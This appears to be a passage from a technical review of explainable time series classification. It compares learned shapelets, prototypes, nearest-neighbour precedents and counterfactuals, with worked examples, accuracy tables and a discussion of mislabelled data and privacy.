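p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A negative weight means that a close match makes class 1 more likely. If y is 1 for a series of class 1 and 0 for the other class, the logistic loss for that series is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

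The loss is near zero when the classifier gives the right class a high probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The program minimises the sum of the losses over all I training series plus λ(w₁² + … + w_K²). The added term, called regularisation, discourages large weights, which tend to come from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

The program takes one series at a time, works out how its share of this total would change with each number, and moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the total. For a weight, the rate of change, or gradient, is

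(p − y)·M_k + 2λw_k / I,

and for w₀ it is p − y. For value number l of shapelet k, the chain rule gives

(p − y) · w_k · [g(1)·(2/L)(s_l − x(l)) + … + g(J)·(2/L)(s_l − x(J+l−1))],

where g(j) = exp(αD(j))·[1 + α(D(j) − M_k)] / [exp(αD(1)) + … + exp(αD(J))]. The factor g(j) measures how much the soft minimum depends on position j. If α is strongly negative and one position matches clearly best, g is close to 1 there and close to 0 elsewhere, so only the best-matching window moves the shapelet. The program multiplies each gradient by a step size, subtracts the result from the current value, and repeats this for many passes through the training set.

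For example, suppose class A is class 1, the shapelet starts as (0,2,0), and the weights are held at w₀ = 1 and w₁ = −1. For A1 the best window is (0,3,0), so the distance is 1/3 and p is 0.66. The gradient for the middle value is (0.66 − 1) × (−1) × (2/3)(2 − 3) = −0.23. Subtracting this negative gradient raises the middle value towards 3, the height of the real spike. For B1, which is flat at zero, p is 0.42 and the gradient is 0.42 × (−1) × (2/3)(2 − 0) = −0.56. Subtracting it also raises the middle value, which moves the shapelet further from B1.

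Learning shapelets together discourages duplicates, unlike picking the top k from a list. The shapelet transform scores each candidate alone, which is why two identical spikes filled the first two columns. Learned shapelets share a single loss, so once one of them matches the spike, a second copy does little to reduce the loss further. Grabocka and colleagues likewise write that their method captures the interaction between shapelets.

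They compared the method with 13 others on 28 datasets and found statistically significant improvements in the number of datasets won and in average rank. Wins and ranks don't show how large the improvements were. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) reports an average accuracy of 77 per cent for learned shapelets on 85 datasets. The method failed completely on some of them, with an accuracy of only 17 per cent on the four-class OliveOil problem, for example. Learning shapelets takes far less time than a full search. On a dataset with 8,926 training series, the 2009 method had not finished after 48 hours, while Wang and colleagues' own version of learned shapelets took 71 minutes.

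### Shapelets that resemble no real series

In the spike example, the middle value keeps rising past 3. At 3 the shapelet matches A1 exactly, so A1 no longer moves the value, but B1 still pushes it up. If the program uses only these two series and keeps the weights fixed, the value settles at about 3.5, where the effects of A1 and B1 balance. The learned shapelet separates the classes better because its spike is taller than any in the training set.

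An extra half unit of height does little harm to an explanation, but when a pattern has dozens of values, the same process can produce shapes that match nothing in the data. The distance to such a shape can still be a good predictor. Wang and colleagues plotted learned shapelets over the series they matched best and found that they often differed clearly from any stretch of the real data. A user who sees such a pattern laid over a recording can't tell what in the recording led to the decision.

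Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second neural network. Their classifier is a simple convolutional network, which slides short lists of numbers, called filters, along the series. They treat the filters as shapelets, although the network multiplies each filter by the series point by point and adds up the products instead of measuring a distance. The second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish filters from real stretches of the training series. Training alternates between improving the classifier, improving the discriminator, and changing the filters so that the discriminator is less able to distinguish them from real stretches.

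In plots for nine datasets, the three most influential filters follow the real series much more closely than ordinary learned shapelets do. This evidence is only visual and includes no measure of resemblance or test with users. Average accuracy on the 85 datasets was 0.76, slightly but significantly below the 0.77 of learned shapelets.

That comparison understates how much accuracy is lost by making the shapelets resemble real data, because the same network without the discriminator scored 0.80. The researchers say the regularisation seems to have helped on three datasets where their method did far better than learned shapelets. But the plain network did better still on all three, so the network itself is more likely the reason. The method also uses 60 filters per class, each spanning 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the series. A two-class problem therefore has 120 patterns, many of them not short.

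Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020), in *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, use a simpler remedy. For each shapelet, they take the distance to its closest match in any training series, multiply it by a constant, and add the result to the quantity the program minimises. In the spike example, this penalty is zero at a height of 3 and grows on either side, so it would pull the learned value from 3.5 back towards 3. The penalty ties each shapelet to one particular training series, whereas the discriminator only requires a filter to look like real data in general. Kidger and colleagues also drop the soft minimum as unnecessary, since an ordinary minimum has a derivative almost everywhere.

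The clearest result is on handwritten digits, which the dataset stores as eight points along the path of the pen. Learned shapelets without the penalty classified 97.5 per cent of test digits correctly and the new method 97.3 per cent, but the two produced very different shapelets. Without the penalty, the digits 0 and 1 had the same most important shapelet, and for five of the ten digits the most important shapelet was closest to a training example of a different digit. With the new method, each digit had its own shapelet, close to an example of that digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 looked alike on the page but ran in opposite directions, because that is how people draw the lower loops of the two digits.

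The method also classified one-second recordings of ten spoken words with 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 44.8 per cent without the changes. Kidger and colleagues converted the shapelets back into sound. The shapelet for "left" sounds like "eft", and the one for "stop" sounds like the whole word. The new method came within one standard deviation of the best result on seven of nine smaller problems, and the older method did so on three.

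These gains can't be credited to the penalty alone, because the new method also learns the length of each shapelet and how much weight to give each measurement channel. The penalty was also very light. The researchers started with a multiplier of 0.001 and lowered it until accuracy on the test data stopped improving, ending at 0.0001. This procedure puts accuracy ahead of resemblance. Because it used the test data to set the penalty, the reported accuracies are slightly inflated.

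### Accuracy against the best methods of 2026

*In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (Cüppers and Vreeken, 2026) compares its method, MASHT, with published results for RDST and other leading classifiers. MASHT passes the series through thousands of random filters and gives the results to a model pretrained on tables of data. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 21 methods, including its own, R2R. R2R retrieves similar series from a store of 100,000 and combines their features with those of a large pretrained network, UniShape. Both comparisons include HIVE-COTE 2.0, an ensemble of four kinds of classifier. One of the four is the Shapelet Transform Classifier, a later version of the transform. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) supplied the multivariate problems, which have several measurements at each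 moment, and most of the scores on them.

| Method | Mean accuracy, 112 univariate problems | Mean accuracy, 71 multivariate problems | Average rank among 21 methods, 128 univariate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDST (random dilated shapelets) | 0.876 | 0.797 | 7.38 |
| Shapelet Transform Classifier | – | 0.784 | – |
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 5.16 |
| MASHT | 0.892 | 0.795 | – |
| UniShape | – | – | 4.47 |
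| R2R with UniShape | – | – | 3.01 |
| Nearest neighbour with time warping | – | 0.683 | – |

On univariate problems, shapelet classifiers are no longer among the most accurate. MASHT's lead over RDST is small, at 1.6 percentage points, but consistent: MASHT is ahead on 75 problems and behind on 32. R2R's lead over RDST is also statistically significant. Ranks exaggerate small differences, though, because a method can drop several places by losing a fraction of a point. On the multivariate problems, RDST performs about as well as the leading methods, and Cüppers and Vreeken found no significant differences among the top methods.

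The Shapelet Transform Classifier is further behind, at 0.871 on 90 univariate problems in *RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026), against 0.900 for the ensemble that contains it. The paper's own method, which like MASHT feeds features from random filters to a pretrained table model, matched the ensemble without any training on the problem. The paper illustrates the method with ShapeletSim, a dataset in which one class is noise and the other is noise with a small triangular pulse at a random position. This is the ideal case for a shapelet, yet 1,000 random filters gave almost perfect accuracy. Since other methods can now detect a short pattern just as well, the remaining reason to prefer a shapelet is that a person can look at it.

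The shapelet classifiers with the best scores are hard for a person to examine. RDST gives its classifier three numbers for each of thousands of patterns, and HIVE-COTE 2.0 combines the output of its shapelet part with that of three other classifiers. The comparisons that produced these scores don't include a shapelet classifier limited to the handful of patterns a person could examine.

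## The case for explaining with a labelled example

People often decide what to do about a new case by remembering an old one. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) mentions physicians, who draw on their experience of past patients, and mechanics, who expect a fault because other vehicles with the same symptoms developed it. Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI that builds programs that work this way. Such a program stores solved cases in a case base. It retrieves the case most like the new problem, reuses its solution, revises the solution where the two problems differ, and retains the result as another case. Nearest-neighbour classification uses only the retrieval and reuse steps.

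### Arguing from precedent

A program that works this way can explain an answer by showing the case behind it. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) argues that this is better than showing a rule. A user may not understand or accept a rule, whereas a past case is something that happened. People also find analogies natural. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) compared the two kinds of explanation on predictions of whether drinkers were over the legal limit, and participants found cases more convincing.

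Nugent and Cunningham also point out that a case stays the same size however complicated the classifier is. A set of rules that imitates a complicated classifier either grows too long to read or leaves things out. They cite an experiment in which a readable imitation kept only 60 per cent of the improvement from combining many classifiers. A single labelled series avoids this problem, which also affects the weighted sum of 75 shapelets in the previous section.

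Another argument is that a classifier learns about its classes only from labelled cases. In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues therefore call data "the natural common language between the user and this model".

People can also look up a real case and dispute it. At least two cardiologists annotated each heartbeat in the collection that Ming and Qu used, so a doctor who doubts an example can go back to the recording and disagree with the annotation. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, a correction takes effect at once, without retraining. In the four-series example, the query got its label, B, from the flat series B1. If someone finds that B1 belongs to class A and corrects the record, the query's label changes to A. The label also changes to A if someone finds that the sensor was unplugged and deletes B1, because the nearest series are then A1 and A2.

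A labelled series consists of recorded measurements and a label that is often somebody's judgement, so being able to check the label matters. Nugent and Cunningham write that past cases are "undoubtedly true" in most applications, but this is too strong for labelled series.

Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, defends the approach but limits it to problems where similar cases have similar outcomes and where the case base is sound and has enough coverage. One explanation he discusses accounts for a car insurance decision by describing an earlier customer, Claire, who had similar driving habits and was in an accident the following year. Participants in the study that used it rated such explanations poorly. Leake thinks they were right to be sceptical, because accidents depend partly on chance and one similar driver proves little. He expects cases to work better for explaining house valuations.

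### The neighbour that decided the label

In one-nearest-neighbour classification, the example shown as the explanation is the one that determined the label. No other method in this section links its explanation to its prediction so directly.

But the nearest case isn't always the most persuasive. Nugent and Cunningham describe work by Doyle and colleagues, who argued for showing a case that lies between the new one and the boundary between the classes. Suppose a program predicts that someone who drank eight units is over the limit. A similar person who was over the limit after six units is better evidence for this than one who was over it after nine. But if the nine-unit case was the nearest and the program shows the six-unit case instead, the user sees a good reason to believe the prediction but doesn't see what the program based it on.

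### Prototypes chosen from the data or learned

Retrieval gives each new series its own example, so a user who wants an overview of a class would have to look through much of the training set. Prototypes are a small set of series that stands in for the rest. Theissler and colleagues define a prototype as a series that represents a set of others that the classifier assigns to the same class. It may be real or synthetic.

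A simple way to choose real examples is k-medoids clustering, which looks for the k series in the data that give the smallest total distance from every series to the nearest of the k. An average of two real series is easier to compute but can look like neither. For example, the average of A1 and A2 is (0,0,1.5,0,0,1.5,0,0), which has two half-height spikes, while every real member of the class has one full spike. Håvardstun and colleagues used k-medoids with Euclidean distance to pick three prototypes per class for daily records such as household power demand and pedestrian counts.

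Other methods learn the prototypes together with the classifier. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a series into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the series from that list. The prototypes are points in the same space as the embeddings. The classifier uses a series' distances to these points, and the decoder turns each point into a curve a person can look at.

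Training reduces the classification and rebuilding errors and keeps every prototype near some training series and every training series near some prototype. When classes overlap, training this way tends to produce prototypes that are extreme cases instead of typical ones. Gee and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as prototypes get closer together. The penalty is one divided by the logarithm of the average squared distance between neighbouring prototypes.

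They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- **Heartbeats of preterm infants.** The task was to sort 15-second recordings into three classes by how far the heart had slowed. With ten prototypes, accuracy was 93.1 per cent, against 92.1 without the penalty. Two prototypes of the most serious class showed different events, a gradual delay between beats and a sudden long one.
- **Breathing.** The classes depended on how long the infant stopped breathing. Accuracy was 82.3 per cent with the penalty and 81.4 without, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.
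- **Spoken digits.** The program identified either the speaker or the digit, and the penalty made accuracy similar or slightly better.

These gains are small, and the heartbeat and breathing results come from the training round with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores of both versions. The researchers also report that using more prototypes raised accuracy but turned nearly perfect decoded curves into noisy ones. A decoded curve has no patient or annotation to check because it isn't a real recording, so the argument from real precedents applies only if the program also shows the nearest real recording.

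Ming and Qu's program, ProSeNet, avoids the decoder by making every prototype the embedding of a real case. Every four rounds of training, it moves each prototype to the embedding of the closest training sequence. For a new series, the program computes its similarity to each prototype as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their embeddings. The similarity is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as d grows. Each prototype has a non-negative weight for each class, and the score of a class is the sum of similarity times weight over all prototypes.

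The sum of an input's similarities to prototypes, each multiplied by the prototype's weight for a class, can serve as the explanation. In one example, a restaurant review praises the pizza and complains about slow service. Its similarity is 0.69 to a prototype with weight 2.1 for "negative" and 0.30 to another with weight 1.1. Together, these add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78 to the negative score.

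ProSeNet sorted about 21,000 test heartbeats into five classes with 97.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 for a similar network without prototypes. It represented 87,000 training heartbeats with 23 prototypes, which two independent cardiologists confirmed were meaningful. Its average recall, the share of each class that the program finds, was higher than the other network's (92.6 per cent against 89.3), but its average precision, the share of heartbeats assigned to a class that belong there, was lower (85.0 per cent against 90.0). ProSeNet therefore raised more false alarms in some classes, and a user would see a plausible prototype beside each one.

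Theissler and colleagues note that all learned prototypes leave the network that produces the embeddings unexplained. The user can see which prototypes a series was close to, but not what makes a series close to a prototype.

### Native guides: adapting a case from another class

An example from another class can show what would have had to be different. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, built a method called Native Guide that makes such counterfactuals from real series:

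1. The program retrieves the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training series from another class. This is the guide.
2. It finds which points matter most to the classifier. For the neural network in their tests, it used a class activation map, which scores each point by its contribution to the class.
3. It takes a short stretch of the guide where the scores are highest and copies the values into the same place in the query.
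4. It runs the classifier on the altered query. If the class hasn't changed, it copies a longer stretch and tries again. In the worst case, it ends up with the whole guide.

The Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the four-series query, (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0), as B, so A1 can be the guide. Suppose the scores select the third reading, where A1 has its spike. Copying that reading from A1 gives (0,0,3,3,0,0,0,0), which is 3 from A1 and 4.24 from B1, so the class changes to A after one step. If the scores selected the fourth reading instead, the first copy would produce a flat line, which is still B, and extending the stretch back to the third reading would then produce A1. The explanation therefore depends on the scores as well as on the guide. The first result also has a spike two readings wide, unlike any of the training series.

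One of the main things Delaney and colleagues tested was whether altered series look realistic. They compared Native Guide with a widely used method that searches freely for a small change that flips the class. On five datasets, both methods produced counterfactuals significantly closer to the query than the unaltered neighbour was, but the free search often did so with erratic spikes at scattered points. They then ran four programs that detect unusual data. These flagged fewer of Native Guide's counterfactuals in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The table gives the share flagged by two of the detectors.

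| Dataset | One-class SVM, free search | One-class SVM, Native Guide | Local outlier factor, free search | Local outlier factor, Native Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated shapes) | 69% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Chinatown (pedestrian counts) | 44% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| Coffee (light spectra) | 25% | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 50% | 16% | 22% | 2% |
| Gun/NoGun | 18% | 11% | 19% | 23% |

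This is good evidence that starting from a real case helps, but the detectors' results differ too much to show how realistic the counterfactuals are. On CBF, one detector flagged half of Native Guide's counterfactuals and the other flagged none. The coffee example is easier to judge. The program turned one type of bean into the other by changing a single part of the spectrum, which carries information about caffeine, and Arabica beans do contain less caffeine than Robusta.

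### Examples the classifier used and examples fetched afterwards

An example can be part of the calculation that produced a label, or a separate program can fetch it once the label is known. Deleting an example that is part of the calculation changes the output. Without B1, the nearest-neighbour classifier gives the query another label, and without one of its prototypes, ProSeNet computes different scores. Deleting a fetched example from the case base changes the explanation the user sees but not the prediction.

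| Method | What the user sees | Is it a real series? | Does the classifier compute with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-nearest-neighbour | The closest training series | Yes | Yes, it alone decides |
| Autoencoder of Gee and colleagues | Decoded prototypes | No | Yes, as embeddings |
| ProSeNet of Ming and Qu | Training sequences chosen as prototypes | Yes | Yes, as embeddings |
| k-medoids beside a black box | Typical training series | Yes | No |
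| Native Guide | A query altered with part of a real series | Only the guide | No |

An example is a cause of a prediction in this sense only if the classifier uses it to compute that prediction. A retrieved series may have helped train the network, but its similarity to the query doesn't show that it noticeably affected the answer. A Native Guide counterfactual isn't a cause either, but it does show that a particular change to the query is enough to make the classifier change its label.

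Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues against showing similar cases unless the classifier is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to it. He says the explanation otherwise implies a way of reasoning that the classifier doesn't use. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues explained predictions of reoffending by reporting how many people with identical features had the predicted outcome. For 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had that outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was meant to support.

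Leake replies that it depends on what the user wants to know. For judging whether the answer is right, a similar case with a reliable label is useful evidence wherever it came from. For judging whether to trust the system, the retrieval has to depend on the same factors as the system's decision. This seems right, but it concedes much of Dodge's point, because a case retrieved on other factors is evidence about the label but doesn't explain how the classifier reached it.

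Twin systems try to explain a neural network's predictions with examples. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) uses the term for a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour program that retrieves examples from the same data. The program gives each input a weight taken from the network. One early technique calculated this weight by setting the input to zero, measuring how much the network's prediction changed, and averaging that change over the training set.

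Giving an input the same weight across the whole dataset can be misleading. For example, the alcohol level in a drinker's blood rises at first and later falls, so an extra half hour can raise or lower it. Nugent and Cunningham therefore vary the inputs slightly around the case being explained, record the black box's outputs, fit a linear model to them, and use its coefficients as the weights for that case alone. The retrieved example is then similar in the inputs that most affect the black box's output around that case. This makes it a better choice of example, but the prediction still doesn't depend on it.

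### Showing which parts of two series match

The main objection to a labelled example is that it presents a whole series without showing which part makes it similar to the one being classified. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, accept that the relevance of a case may not be clear to the user, and Delaney and colleagues criticise prototypes for not revealing the stretches that separate the classes.

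Defenders of examples can reply that the program could draw the comparison it made between the two series. With Euclidean distance this is easy, because the program only has to mark the readings where the two series differ. In the four-series example, it would mark one reading for B1 and two for A1. A user who saw both marked pairs would have the complete reason for the label B and could object that the classifier had counted one misplaced spike twice. The comparison with B1 alone would show where the two series agree, but not why the classifier chose B over A.

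Showing both pairs may lower people's ratings of an explanation. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, tested explanations of blood-alcohol predictions, which use a table of facts rather than a time series. A short table of similarities and differences improved people's ratings of the nearest case, but adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome lowered them. Ratings don't measure understanding, however, so the second case may still be informative.

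Time warping can match points at different times, so the display has to connect them. Schander, Schultheis and Bergmann (2026) developed a tool for this in *Explanation of Similarities in Temporal Case-Based Reasoning by Visualization*. Their tool plots both series on the same axes and draws a line between each pair of matched points. They reviewed the existing ways to draw the similarity of two series and rejected the more abstract ones, such as coloured grids, because users can't easily trace a coloured square back to a moment in the recording.

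The colour of a line shows how similar its two points are, and clicking the line shows their times, values and similarity. Where one point matches several, the lines fan out, so the user can see that the program has stretched part of a series. A slider limits the view to a shorter interval, and a separate chart shows whether the overall similarity is unusually high for the case base.

Eleven people tried the tool on recordings from a model factory and gave it an average school grade of 1.8, on the German scale where 1 is best. This is only weak support for the reply. All eleven already knew the underlying software and had experience with similarity measures, yet those who knew less about the particular measures had some difficulty. The researchers asked whether the tool seemed suitable, but did not test whether people could use it to find the part that mattered or to notice a wrong label.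 The series were also very short. The numerical series had a median of three points, and the longest series in the case base had 59, while a Gun/NoGun recording has 150. The researchers warn that longer series could clutter the display.

The reply is also harder to make for learned prototypes. ProSeNet compares two embeddings that each summarise a whole series, so it has no matched points to connect. The classifier *ProtoTSNet* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing parts of series, and it shows each prototype as a whole training series with the relevant fragment in colour. For a dataset of hand movements in 15 classes, it plots the path of the hand and marks the fragment in blue. With two prototypes per class, the pair sometimes covered nearly the same fragment of the same recording, and sometimes came from quite different movements. The user gets a short pattern to look for, as with a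 shapelet, and the complete labelled recording it came from.

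## What a shapelet leaves out: the source series, its label and its context

Once a program has found a good shapelet, it can discard the series that the pattern came from, because it needs only the pattern and a cut-off distance to test a new series. Gordon, Hendler and colleagues, in *Local-Shapelets for Fast Classification of Spectrographic Measurements*, define a shapelet as a pair of these two things, where the pattern is some consecutive measurements from a training series. The pair doesn't include a class label or a record of where the measurements came from, whereas a labelled example comes with its label and, if someone kept one, a record of its origin.

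### The two explanations part by part

The table compares the two explanations for the query in the four-series example, (0,0,0,3,0,0,0,0).

| Part | Shapelet (0,3,0) | Labelled example B1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Three values laid over the query | Eight values beside the query |
| Distance to the query | 0 | 3 |
| Cut-off | 1.5, the split threshold | None, since B1 only has to be the closest |
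| Position | Third to fifth points of the query | All eight points, in order |
| Class | A, because both training series within the threshold are A | B, because that is B1's label |
| Origin | A1 or A2 | B1 |

The shapelet's class comes from a count over the training set. The two series within the threshold belong to class A and the other two to class B, so a match indicates A. B1's label, by contrast, is a judgement about B1 alone and would stay the same if every other series changed.

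The shapelet has two possible origins because the spike occurs in both A1 and A2. Ye and Keogh's program replaces its stored candidate only when a new one has a higher gain, so it keeps the spike from whichever of the two series it reads first. Their tie-breaking rules can't separate the two spikes, because both have the same length and the same distance to every series. A display that named A1 as the source would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that A1 mattered more than A2.

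### A series with the wrong label

Suppose someone adds a fifth series, B3, with the same eight values as A1 but the wrong label, B. The training set now has two A series and three B series. Before the addition, its entropy was 0.693, and splitting on the spike removed all of it, for a gain of 0.693.

- Before the cut, the entropy is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.6730.
- The near group is A1, A2 and B3. Its entropy is 0.6365, and it holds three-fifths of the series, so it contributes 0.3819.
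- The far group is B1 and B2, so its entropy is 0.
- The gain is 0.6730 − 0.3819 = 0.2911.

A1 and B3 are identical, so every split leaves them on the same side, and no pattern can achieve a gain above 0.2911. The spike is still the shapelet, but if the program reads B3 first, it takes the spike from B3. The shapelet then comes from a series labelled B but indicates class A, because two of the three series containing the spike are labelled A.

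The user still sees three coloured points and the rule "distance 0, below 1.5, therefore A". This is partly a strength, since one wrong label has not changed the answer. But the display does not show that the training set contains an error. If it also showed the count, two A and one B, the user might suspect a mistake but would not know which series to check.

The wrong label can also add a meaningless pattern to the tree. The near group now has mixed labels, so the program tries to split it. Three-point patterns can't split it because A1 and A2 contain the same ones, but four-point patterns can. The pattern (0,0,0,3) occurs only in A2, and (3,0,0,0) occurs only in A1 and B3. The two have equal gain, and the query contains both. If the program keeps (0,0,0,3), the query joins A2 and is classified as A. If it keeps (3,0,0,0), the query joins A1 and B3, one labelled A and the other B, so the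 tree has no basis for choosing a class.

A labelled example can expose the error, but only if the program retrieves B3. With Euclidean distance, it still retrieves B1, which is at distance 3 from the query, while B3 is at 4.24. With unconstrained time warping, A1, A2 and B3 are all at distance zero from the query. If the program picks B3, it classifies the query as B and shows a series with a spike and the label B. Anyone who then compares B3 with A1 will see that they are identical but have different labels, so either one label is wrong or these measurements can't separate the classes.

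In that case the user can discover the error only after it has caused a wrong answer. A vote among the three nearest series would avoid this. The vote would assign the query to class A, two to one, and B3 would be on the screen with the other two series.

### Position and order

The original shapelet method uses the smallest distance between the shapelet and any part of the series, so the position of the match doesn't affect the classification. A user could easily think it does, because a shapelet display marks where the pattern matches.

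This is a problem for light spectra, in which each point stands for a frequency. Substances differ in which frequencies they absorb, so the same dip means different things at different frequencies. Gordon and colleagues therefore add a third item to the pair, the position from which the program cut the pattern. Their program looks for a match only within a set radius of that position. For food spectra, they set the radius to zero because noise distorts the shape but doesn't shift the frequencies. Signals from lightning need a larger radius because the upper atmosphere can shift them.

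Gordon and colleagues mainly wanted speed, and they report that their local-shapelets cut learning and classification times by two orders of magnitude without losing accuracy. Local-shapelets also make the explanation more specific, because the user learns both the shape the program looked for and roughly the frequency at which it looked.

In the four-series example, the spike starts at the second point of A1 and the fifth point of A2. With a radius of zero, the spike from A1 matches neither A2 nor the query. To match A2, it needs a radius of three, which covers five of the six possible positions. A user who saw that radius would know that the spike's position had hardly mattered.

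Theissler and colleagues describe another method, Localized Random Shapelets, which uses either the distance alone or both the distance and the location for each shapelet. The user can then see whether the classifier took a pattern's location into account.

A classifier that receives only a series' distance to each of several patterns also loses the order of those patterns. Lee and colleagues tested this with artificial series that had two peaks, each 11 points long, at random positions in background noise. The class depended on whether an upward peak came before or after a downward one in one dataset, and on whether the peaks were 20 or 50 points apart in the other. With shapelets fixed at 11 points, four shapelet methods had accuracies between 49.8 and 55.2 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

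Lee and colleagues say that longer shapelets, which span both peaks, can reach perfect accuracy. But the marked stretch then includes the noise between the peaks, so the user can't tell which part matters. Their method, INSHAPE, cuts patterns from the series it is classifying and sets all other points to zero. A neural network then classifies the result, with every pattern still in its original position.

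The experiment doesn't cover methods such as RDST, which let the classifier infer the order by recording where each pattern matches. A whole labelled series always shows the order and the gap, but the user has to notice them.

### Height, other channels and the subject

*Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi, 2021), a preprint on RDST, lists four ways a shapelet can separate two series. The pattern may occur in only one series, or in both but at different places, at different scales or a different number of times. Normalisation hides the difference in scale. According to the preprint, nobody can know whether scale matters without prior knowledge, so RDST normalises about 80 per cent of its shapelets by default and leaves the rest as they are.

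Normalisation also affects what a program can display. The *RandomShapeletTransform* in aeon, a Python library for time series, stores its shapelets in normalised form. It would store (0, 3, 0) as (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), so a user who wants to know how high the spike was has to go back to the source series.

Many recordings have several channels, such as one for each sensor. Theissler and colleagues explain that if a shapelet comes from a single channel, the program measures its distance only in that channel. The user doesn't see what the other sensors recorded at the same time. Some methods instead use multivariate shapelets, which cover the same stretch of every channel.

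A shapelet also leaves out facts about the subject. In Ye and Keogh's wheat data, the classes are harvest years, but the samples belong to several types of wheat. If one type was more common in a certain year, a shapelet for that year might be a sign of the type instead. A labelled example could reveal this only if its record included the type, and Ye and Keogh did not know the types. For the gun recordings, they did have the source video, and they needed it to explain that the dip occurs because an empty hand swings too far.

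Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue in *C-SHAP for time series* that neither single points nor subsequences capture all the relevant patterns. They propose explaining predictions with concepts, which they define as high-level patterns extracted from the data.

### When nothing matches

A program can highlight the stretch of a recording that matches a shapelet only if such a stretch exists. In Ye and Keogh's tree for the gun recordings, the shapelet is the dip that appears when the hand is empty, and the tree labels a recording Gun if it lacks the dip. The program would therefore report a gun because it found no dip, and a guard who asked why would have no stretch of the recording to look at.

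A "no match" result depends on the whole series, because every window has to be too far from the pattern. In a 150-point recording, that means all 113 windows of 38 points. The program could mark the closest window, but that may not help. In B1, all six windows are (0,0,0), at distance 3 from the spike, so none is closer than the others.

"No match" can also group series that have little in common. Suppose a faulty sensor produces eight nines. The distance to (0,3,0) is 14.1, far above the threshold of 1.5, so the rule assigns class B. A larger distance makes this answer look safer, even though the series is nothing like B1 or B2. The nearest-neighbour method would also assign class B, but it would show the flat line at 9 beside B2, a flat line at 2, and give the distance between them as 19.8. The user could see that even the closest past case was a poor match.

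One partial remedy is for the program to draw the missing pattern next to the series, so that the user at least knows what it looked for. Theissler and colleagues describe another, LASTS, which explains a black box by generating artificial series similar to the query and fitting a tree of shapelets to them. Its rules list the patterns that a series must and must not contain to get a certain label.

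A program can also keep patterns for every class, as aeon does, so that each class has a chance of a positive match. But a class may have no pattern of its own. B1 is all zeros and B2 is all twos, so they share no stretch, and only the missing spike distinguishes them both from class A.

### What the pattern gains without the case

Leaving out the case has advantages besides speed. *Feature-based time-series analysis* (2017) points out that a shapelet classifier ignores shapes that don't help to separate the classes, which should help it generalise and cope with noise. The spike rule sums up four series in three values and a threshold. Showing B1 takes eight values, and B1 on its own doesn't show how common such a series is in class B.

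Privacy seems to be another advantage of shapelets. A nearest-neighbour program has to keep the training series and shows one with each answer. If the series are heart recordings, a doctor would see another patient's entire recording and diagnosis. A tree with one or two shapelets shows only fragments, and its owner can delete the rest of the training data.

A found shapelet is an exact copy of part of somebody's record. Anyone who already has the full recording can slide the shapelet along it and find a distance of zero. If the pattern is long and the measurements are precise, a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it shows that the person was in the training set. Normalising the shapelet doesn't prevent this, because the searcher can normalise the recording too. A three-point spike that occurs in several series reveals much less.

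How much shapelets expose also depends on their number and length. By default, aeon keeps up to ten shapelets per training series, to a maximum of 1,000, and a shapelet can be as long as the shortest series. For the 50 training recordings of Gun/NoGun, that means up to 500 shapelets, some of which could be entire recordings. So the claim that shapelets expose less is reasonable for a small tree but doubtful for a large transform.

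Lee and colleagues note that the public archives they used contain no personally identifiable information, so results on the usual test problems can't answer the question.

Deleting the source series also makes it harder to remove a person's data later. If a patient withdraws consent, the owner of a nearest-neighbour program deletes one record. The owner of a shapelet program has to know which shapelets came from that patient, which means keeping the link between shapelet and person that deleting the source was supposed to remove.

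### Whether a shapelet counts as an example

Reviews classify shapelets as different kinds of explanation. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, put them under "explaining models through representative examples", together with methods that return the nearest training cases. Theissler and colleagues sort explanations by how much of a series they use, so they put shapelets under subsequences, and whole prototypes and counterfactuals under instances.

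A shapelet can separate the classes without representing the class its source series is labelled with. The spike from the mislabelled series B3 would illustrate class B if it were shown as a labelled example, but as a shapelet it indicates class A. Rojat and colleagues rely on the informal definition of shapelets as "maximally representative of a class", which doesn't account for this difference because it would make a shapelet a small example of its class.

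This classification is partly right, because a shapelet found by search comes from a real case, which a person can examine if the program has kept it. But Rojat and colleagues also describe shapelets as global explanations, because the search can cover the whole dataset. This fits the count behind a shapelet's class and is a good reason not to group shapelets with single cases.

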